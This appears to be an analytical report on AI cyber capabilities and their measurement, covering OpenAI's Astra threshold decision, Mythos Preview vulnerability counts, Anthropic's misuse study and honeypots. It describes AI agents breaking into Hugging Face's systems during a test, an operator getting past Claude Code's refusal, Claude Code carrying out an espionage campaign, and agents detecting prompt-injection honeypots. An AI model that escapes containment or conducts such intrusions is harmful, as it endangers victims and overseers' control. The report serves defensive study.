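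Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. The final decision also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Before the warning about Astra, AI agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the ExploitGym test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its research systems more secure.

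On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and its experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, encrypted the model, restricted access to it, and began monitoring all its actions as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

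OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and many Astra projects were waiting to move to safer systems. If the new monitoring flagged a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also said that it would revise the framework. It had expected to finish this update before any model reached Critical, but it already suspected that one had.

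The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. It put Astra on sale two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI initially limited more advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

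### How much judgement the decision took

No single score settled whether GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. For most of its biological tests, the system card gives a score that would suggest danger, but its discussion of the cyber tests gives no such score. The perfect ExploitBench score was the most striking result, but recall made it one of the least reliable.

The decision relied heavily on tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and allowed it to run up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored safety and checked results but did not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that the copy they had given it lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release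 in another 12 hours. An automated grader might have counted the first exploit as a success against a hardened browser.

OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of this evidence. A company keen to avoid delay could have argued that Astra fell short, because two products are not obviously "many" and Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's later Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's choice on the second condition, although only for a network without live defenders.

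The promised action was also open to interpretation. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and its two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause cannot be attributed to the threshold. The framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so the company had to decide what was sufficient when it already had the model, and then judge whether it had done enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the policy did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide and so was not much of a commitment.

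### Who gained time

The first warning came 25 days before the formal declaration and 27 days before release. OpenAI used that time to strengthen its security and safeguards. Under the framework, staff were to start on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. That fits the cost-loss rule, because the framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and even a small probability of such losses justifies an expensive precaution.

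Other organisations learned on 7 August that a powerful model was coming, but the announcement did not identify any flaw they could repair. Their lead time ends when attackers can freely use the same skills. If the safeguards hold, that would happen between early January and early April 2027, about five to eight months after the announcement, based on adding AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag to Astra's release date.

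That estimate fails if someone finds a reliable jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

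The rule also binds only OpenAI. If another developer released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the framework would let OpenAI relax its own safeguards, provided that it announced the change, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and kept them stronger than the other developer's.

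## Flaws found by defenders: Claude Mythos Preview and the rise in reported vulnerabilities

Software makers now search their own products for flaws using the same kind of model that could help attackers. The number of flaws they find is an intermediate measure between a laboratory test and an attack. The software is in real use and a criminal would need the same skill to find the same flaws, but no one has yet been harmed.

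Many of these flaws are listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry is called a CVE, and hundreds of organisations, mostly software vendors and security firms, can issue them.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on public sale. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

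### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, such as a place where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Exploit development means working out the exact input that uses the weakness to cause a crash or take control of the machine.

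Even a serious flaw may not be enough for an attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the Firefox browser runs each web page's code inside a sandbox, so an attacker who exploits one flaw usually needs others to escape it. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check its ratings. It rates a flaw as high severity based on how the program crashes and assumes that a determined attacker could use it. This makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw and frees staff to look for more. But it means that a count of serious flaws is a count of possible starting points for attacks.

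### Seven months ahead of trend

To measure exploit development, Epoch AI collected about fifteen benchmarks, converted the results to percentages and combined them in an index. It adjusted some scores to account for impossible tasks. For example, ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the attack the test requires, so Epoch AI counted a score of 65% as 100%.

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation. Mythos Preview had almost reached the ceiling on two older tests, Cybench and CyberGym, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym still separated it from GPT-5.5.

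Epoch AI then drew a straight-line trend through the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), with a score the trend would not have reached until about November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early checkpoint had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview stood out.

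The index has weaknesses. Some of its benchmarks score a single attempt, while OpenAI's cyber ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. Only one of the fifteen benchmarks tests defensive work, and almost all the others test exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used counts of published vulnerabilities for that skill.

### The rise in published flaws

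The 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project, published 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The July figure was about five times the highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement.

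The monthly totals for all issuers, in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), rose later but kept rising through the autumn.

| Month | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was not the only cause of the rise. The total for all issuers fell slightly in April, the month of the announcement. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) charts twenty large vendors and shows a rise that had begun by February. Mythos Preview may account for part of that early rise, because Anthropic and others used it to look for bugs before the announcement.

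Publication also lags discovery. By convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. A flaw found on 7 April could stay secret until 6 July. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what its models can do, but they can still be a leading indicator of attacks.

Changes in record-keeping also affect the totals. The Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and then issued them for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the count without making Linux any less secure. In May 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) forecast 65,632 CVEs for the year and warned that the total depended partly on GitHub continuing to add records in bulk. It predicted 5,593 CVEs for November, less than a third of the number that appeared.

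Grouping bugs under one CVE can also hide flaws. Mozilla fixed 316 bugs in Firefox 150 that its own staff had found, but recorded them under three CVEs. Anyone counting CVEs would have missed almost all of one of the best-documented surges in AI-assisted discovery.

### Separating the model from the money

Project Glasswing brought a new model and a surge in spending at the same time, and either could have raised the number of flaws found. Suppose a team spends $10,000 searching with an old model and finds 20 flaws, then spends $100,000 with a new model and finds 150, or 7.5 times as many. If the old model would have found 100 flaws with the larger budget, the extra money accounts for a fivefold rise and the better model for a further 50%. Separating the two effects would require testing the old model at $100,000.

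Firefox comes closest to a real comparison. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It credited 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview's work on Firefox 150. Anthropic says those 271 were over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla credited its progress to both better models and better ways of using them. Its engineers built a system that ran many searches in parallel, each aimed at one file, and had the model write a test to prove that each suspected bug was real. They tuned this system on Opus 4.6 before they switched models, and they did not publish what either search cost. In Mythos Preview's favour, Opus 4.6 searched first and presumably found some of the easier bugs, which made the new model's search harder.

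A fair test would give both models the same frozen copies of programs that no AI had scanned, the same search system and the same budget in dollars. Dollars are a better unit than tokens because models differ in price, and price limits an attacker. The programs' maintainers would then judge the findings without knowing which model had made them. Testers would need to repeat the comparison at several budgets, since a cheap model might do better with $1,000 and worse with $100,000.

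The budget should also include the time people spend checking results. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. If so, a comparison of computing costs alone would miss most of the improvement.

### The curl result

Sceptics most often cite the case of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan of its source code that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg counted three of the others as false positives and the fourth as an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.

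Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were published as vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

Epoch AI thought the earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found, which would leave curl nearly clean. But in June, Paganini (2026) reported in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that a new release had fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years. The security firm AISLE had found six of the 18. According to AISLE (2026), which has its own scanning tool to promote, Stenberg's post set off a wave of research on curl.

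*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the project brought forward another release in October to fix a high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some may have been in new code, and some finders may have used newer models, but the 25-year-old bug was certainly there in May. A single scan by Mythos Preview had missed flaws that more people found with more attempts, which shows the spending effect again within one program.

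A second Anthropic scan in November showed the errors more clearly. Stenberg recounted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it produced 45 vulnerability reports, of which the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

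That confirmation rate of 11% is far below Anthropic's own figure, mostly because the two count different problems as vulnerabilities. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws its models had found in open-source software, and had judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix as valid. In curl, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem of some kind.

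*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos Preview is especially good at judging severity, although the sample covers only the small share of findings that have reached maintainers and received a rating.

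### The sceptics' case and the reply

The sceptics' case goes beyond curl. Epoch AI notes AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, written in mid-2026, found that only 24 of the 100 busiest CVE issuers had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, and that growth in total CVEs had quickened as early as October 2022. It also criticised analysts who pick a group of issuers, add up their counts and declare a spike caused by AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that by 9 November VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total.

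Some of these points are weaker than they look. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it in a large program. Empirical Security did its analysis before the biggest monthly rises, and a minority of issuers can cause a large rise if they are big. The 442 CVEs are a poor measure of Project Glasswing because partners usually record flaws in their own products under their own names. Several partners also reported results very different from curl's. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the false positive rate was better than human testers'. However, these partners had privileged access to the model and chose what to publish.

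The sceptics' strongest argument is that AI-assisted discovery does not depend on Mythos Preview. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whose company had found few CVEs to credit to Anthropic, told *The Register* that AI search was driving "a majority" of the increase. Many researchers and firms were scanning code with whatever tools they had.

This makes the warning more urgent. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start if no other model could find these flaws. If public models could already find them, so could attackers, and part of the lead time was already lost before April. Despite his doubts about Mythos Preview, Stenberg argued that a project that does not use AI to check its code leaves attackers time to find and exploit its flaws.

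### The wave of patches

Each flaw that defenders find creates work for those who must fix it and for everyone who must install the fix. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates fixing problems that had built up over decades. Marinho's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release for August covered 418 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical. VulnCheck's count of CVEs for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. A separate tally, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025.

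Repairs have not kept up with reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its members could rest.

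People have to check and record each flaw, so their capacity limits how fast the count can rise. CVEs rose by 14% from September to October 2026 but by only 1% from October to November, and the number of serious ones fell. The easier flaws may be running out, or the people who process reports may have reached their limit. One month of flat figures is too little to tell which, so it is not good evidence that AI models have stopped improving.

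Publication also shortens the time defenders have. Until a flaw is public, an attacker has to find it independently. After that, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed five hours to turn one such fix into a working exploit. A company that takes 30 days to install updates has no usable lead time against an attacker that fast, however early the software's maker found the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that attackers had exploited 141 vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

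Whether better models or bigger budgets led to the flaws being found hardly matters to a company deciding how many people should handle updates. If its suppliers issue four times as many patches, it has to choose which to install first. Severity ratings are unreliable for making that choice when Claude and the maintainers disagree so widely about them.

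## Records of misuse: the accounts Anthropic banned

A count of newly found flaws shows what attackers could exploit, but not whether they are using AI in attacks. Providers' logs of misuse are more direct evidence of that. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic published a study of such misuse over one year.

### What a provider can see

The victim of an attack sees only what reaches its own network, such as a malicious file or a login at an odd hour. Investigators can sometimes infer that AI was involved from commands that arrive faster than anyone could type, or from malware that contacts a model while it runs, but they usually cannot prove it. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the British security firm Sophos, describes one case as unusual because the attackers had left their development framework on a device the firm could access.

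A provider can read its customers' requests. If a customer asks for code that locks a company's files and switches off its antivirus software, the provider has evidence that AI was involved and often of what the customer intends. The provider may also have this evidence early, because criminals usually build their tools before they use them. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, 560 had used its model Claude to develop malware. A provider that acts at this stage may do so before there is a victim, and long before any breach appears in the statistics.

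Mainly the provider benefits from this lead time. The study covers March 2025 to March 2026, so some of the activity was almost 15 months old by the time outsiders could read about it.

### From banned accounts to a risk score

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose those with enough detail to show which methods the user was attempting, so the 832 are neither all the accounts banned in the year studied nor a random sample of them. The researchers also counted each account as one "actor", although one person can open several accounts.

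The team summarised each account's activity, picked out the methods described and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which are aims such as hiding from defenders or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each one. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Each account also received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

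- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's bad intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model can enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the API, through which other programs call the model, score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or possible consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

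Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the factors to avoid this. Suppose an account scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, because the user has working malware but no known victim. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 60. The higher figure is more useful for early warning, since this user may be about to attack somebody.

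The drawback is that very different cases can have the same total. An attacker who did serious damage with little help from the model might also score 60, with 20 for threat, 10 for vulnerability and 30 for impact. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Mostly preparation

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Besides the 67% who developed malware, 65% used Claude to disguise files or code, and 55% to disable or get around security tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

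That figure may be low partly because Anthropic closes an account when it detects misuse, so some attackers may have lost access before they began moving through networks. Others may have done this without AI or with another company's model.

Lateral movement was nevertheless the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled users attempted about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A wide range of methods, which security teams have long treated as a sign of an experienced attacker, is much weaker evidence of experience when a model supplies the expertise.

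### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the accounts divide about evenly between the two halves, a gap that wide would occur by chance far less than once in a million times. Guru and colleagues took the increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

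The study accepts that better detection may have contributed to the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. If Anthropic became better at spotting live intrusions, it would have banned more of the people attempting them, even if attackers as a whole had not changed. As evidence of a real shift, the study cites changes in what people asked for. Account discovery, which means listing the user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But better detection of live intrusions would also produce this pattern, so it cannot settle whether attackers changed. These changes are also modest beside the 1.7-fold rise, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

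The choice of well-documented accounts could also have affected the result. Suppose Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts in each half, and 200 were of medium or higher risk both times. If in the first half it had enough detail on half of those 200 and a quarter of the other 800, its sample would contain 100 riskier accounts out of 300, or 33%. If in the second half it had enough detail on only a tenth of the other 800, the sample would contain 100 riskier accounts out of 180, or 56%, with no change in the attackers. Nothing in the study suggests so large a change in documentation, but a random sample of all bans would have ruled out this effect.

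The headline figure is the share of accounts scoring above a cut-off, so a small rise in the average score can change it a lot. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of less than 6 points would move the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Small changes in how accounts are scored could add up to that. Claude grades users' technical skill, and classifiers supply part of the impact score, so an update to either could have raised later scores. A shift towards Claude Code would also have added points, although users of the chat window, the API and the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable scores.

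When Guru and colleagues removed the skill component to test its effect, the order of the accounts hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96), so skill grades do not determine which accounts rank highest. The marking could still have changed over time, because raising every later account's score by the same amount could leave much of the order intact. Re-marking both halves with one frozen version of the classifiers and the grading model would be a better test.

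The rise probably reflects some real movement towards live operations, but how much is uncertain. As the study states, a rising share does not show that the number of attackers is growing. To show that, Anthropic would need a count of misuse that did not depend on how hard it looked.

### Verizon's analysis of 793 accounts

Anthropic had already shared eleven months of these records with the American telecoms company Verizon for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. That analysis covered 793 accounts, and fewer than 1% were high or critical risk. The rise that Anthropic reported two weeks later must therefore consist almost entirely of accounts moving from low risk to medium. The two sets of accounts overlap so heavily that neither publication independently confirms the other.

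Verizon examined whether attackers were using AI for unusual or familiar methods. It measured how common each ATT&CK technique was by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. Across 9,897 observations, the median technique had 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

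The method is biased towards that conclusion. An analyst who must match every action to an existing entry cannot discover a new kind of action, and Verizon notes that "rare" does not mean novel. An attack through a flaw that AI discovered yesterday could fall under the same entry as an attack through a ten-year-old flaw. The records also end in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon joked that its assessment might be out of date by publication.

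Others have reached a similar view from different cases. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025, and notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. It judges that groups with moderate resources benefit most, because they have enough skill to check a model's output but could not previously work as fast. Known methods can still do more harm if more people can use them, and Verizon expects the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations to widen.

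Verizon could also compare the misuse records with actual breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the methods for getting into a network that Anthropic's users sought help with, but the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely moved for several years in Verizon's data. One possible reason is that AI brings weaker groups up to a normal standard of written English without making their emails more successful. That explanation is uncertain, because Microsoft, which CSIS cites, found people 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails. The number of breaches that began with phishing may also have risen even though the share stayed flat, if total breaches grew. Still, heavy use of AI for phishing in the misuse records has so far been a poor predictor of a change in how breaches begin.

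The misuse records were at least more recent than the breach data. Verizon published its report on 19 May 2026, about 80 days after the misuse records ended and 200 days after the last of the year's breaches.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It disclosed the campaign that November. The group had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, and the agent carried out most of the work.

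The operators ran Claude Code on a machine set up for penetration testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. The agent scanned dozens of internet-facing services. It exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and other credentials there, and used them to reach other systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records. People chose the overall direction and ordered the final download.

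GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is more than the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A user who asked for 30 scripts over six months, each for a different technique, would have the same ATT&CK technique count as a user whose agent ran 30 techniques in sequence against a live target, choosing each based on the results of the last. ATT&CK has entries for each technique but none for an AI agent that links them and decides what to do next.

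Anthropic's score did separate this campaign, GTG-1002, from the rest, with the maximum of 100. But the company published the score after investigating the campaign, so the result shows only that the score fits a case its designers already knew, not that it would have identified the campaign in time to stop it.

Guru and colleagues expect techniques such as lateral movement to become common among all misusers and so stop distinguishing the most dangerous ones. They think the better sign will be scaffolding, the code and tools an attacker builds around a model so it can carry out many stages of an attack unaided. Anthropic is developing ways to detect multi-step autonomous activity and is discussing new ATT&CK categories with MITRE. If ATT&CK changes, analysts will have to reclassify older records too, or the new categories will look like a sudden change in attackers' behaviour.

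### Where the logs go blank

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions under which attackers would move from monitored services to models on their own machines: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, safeguards become too restrictive to work around, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models. An attacker can compensate for a weaker model by running it longer or building better scaffolding, so the switch could come before open-weight models fully catch up.

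A falling count of banned accounts is hard to interpret. Stricter safeguards might have stopped the misuse, or they might have moved it to where Anthropic cannot see it. Skilled users are the most able to leave, so the logs could come to cover mainly novices while the serious threat grows elsewhere.

CSIS describes one operator who used both Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Claude Code at first refused to carry out reconnaissance, but the operator got past the refusal and began live attacks within 40 minutes. A refusal is a very early signal, but this one gave no more lead time than that, and neither company's logs held the whole operation.

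Anthropic selected the accounts, designed the score and decided when to publish, and it has a commercial interest in how its safeguards look. Verizon had access to the records and provided a partial check by adding its own measure of rarity and comparing the results with breaches. But outside researchers cannot rescore the accounts or see which ones Anthropic left out.

Other sources of intelligence on attackers may also become less informative. Criminals who discuss AI on open forums can move to private channels. Developers of public hacking tools may hold back their best features, as the maker of HexStrike-AI did out of concern about helping attackers. Forensic work may become harder as models get better at hiding evidence of their activity, and attackers can fake the signs that investigators look for. The essay presents measuring what models can do as more promising than observing how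 skilled attackers use them. If that is right, laboratory tests will increasingly have to substitute for direct evidence of attacks.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks vulnerable and records whoever attacks it, without harm to a real victim. It needs no cooperation from a model provider and can catch an agent running on any model, including an open-weight one.

In late 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put such a decoy on the internet, a server that accepts remote logins. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes the method, which uses prompt injection: planting instructions in text that a language model will read. An ordinary attack script ignores the instructions, but an AI agent may obey them and reveal itself. A person could also follow them, so the researchers checked the response time too. They called an attacker that passed only the injection test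 a potential agent, and one that passed both tests a confirmed agent.

The figures for the first three months come from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by the project team, and the latest figures come from the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

| Period | Attack attempts | Potential AI agents | Confirmed AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a few weeks, 2024 | 800,000 | 6 | – |
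| First three months | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

Three confirmed agents in 16.6 million attempts is about one in 5.5 million. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and agents are so rare that false alarms could outnumber them even with an excellent test. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would raise about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 potential agents on the dashboard. Those 14 attempts came from only seven internet addresses, two of which are almost identical.

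Attempts are also a poor basis for judging how many attackers use AI, because one address made over 156,000, presumably with a simple script, while each confirmed agent made one. A generic login server mostly attracts people who scan the whole internet for easy targets. A group like GTG-1002, which picks its victims, would have little reason to touch it. The low count is fair evidence that AI agents were rare in mass scanning in 2025, but almost no evidence of how common they were in targeted attacks.

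The test will probably miss more agents as models improve. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a November paper on identifying the models and software behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist prompt injection. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. One penetration-testing agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the tell-tale signs, and 19% without the list. A honeypot could therefore record a small, steady number of AI agents while their real number rose sharply.

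Newer decoys try to avoid this problem by exploiting the attacking software. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven that the security firm NebuSec built for ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing agent that criminals also use. In laboratory tests, six of the decoys ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, the closed environment in which it works, in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. None of the decoys that worked depended on prompt injection, so they could still work against a model trained to ignore planted instructions. However, NebuSec tested only one version of one tool and has not yet shown how often the decoys catch criminals on the open internet.

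## Time to detection: Mandiant's dwell time figures

Misuse logs and honeypots record what attackers do, but dwell time also depends on how well victims monitor their systems. Mandiant publishes the median dwell time every year. It rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, the largest increase in a series that goes back to 2011, during a year when attackers were adopting AI.

### How Mandiant calculates the median

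For each intrusion it investigates, Mandiant counts the days between the first evidence of the attacker and the detection, then takes the median, or middle value, of all the cases. If five intrusions lasted 2, 6, 14, 90 and 400 days, the median is 14 days and the mean is about 102. A single very long case can distort the mean but hardly affects the median. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how long the longest intrusions last, since it would still be 14 days if the 400-day case had lasted 4,000.

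The cases come from Mandiant's work for clients that suffered targeted attacks. The latest edition covers activity that Mandiant identified between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Kutscher and his colleagues released it on 23 March 2026, 82 days after the year ended.

The real delay is longer because an intrusion enters the data only when someone finds it. A suspected Chinese spying group hid a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network equipment, and according to Kutscher those intrusions lasted 393 days on average. An intrusion of that length that Mandiant identified on 1 January 2025 would have begun in early December 2023, more than two years before the figure reached readers. If Mandiant keeps to its usual timetable, the first edition to cover the months after the Claude Mythos Preview announcement will appear in spring 2027, and it will leave out any intrusion from 2026 that nobody has yet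 found.

### The series since 2015

The median dwell time was 416 days in 2011. The table starts in 2015, the first year for which Kutscher gives separate figures for intrusions that victims discovered themselves and those they learned of from someone else.

| Year | All cases (days) | Victim discovered it | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
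| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The older values match those Mandiant gave at the time. SecurityWeek, for example, reported a fall from 205 days in 2014 to 146 in 2015. But not every figure covers a calendar year. The 78 days for 2018 cover October 2017 to September 2018, as MeriTalk (2019) noted. Mandiant also described the rise in 2024 as the first since it began publishing in 2010, although its table shows a small rise in 2017.

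Better detection explains only part of the long fall in dwell time. Security MEA's *FireEye releases FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2020 report* (2020) reports that Mandiant's consultants attributed the drop to 56 days to better detection programmes, but also to the spread of ransomware and of programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Such attacks tend to be discovered sooner. Google Cloud, the division that now includes Mandiant, made a similar point about the fall to 10 days in 2023. It added that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients with the clients' permission, need only five to seven days on average to reach their goals. A typical intruder in 2023 therefore had time to do the same before being detected.

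### When the mix of cases changes

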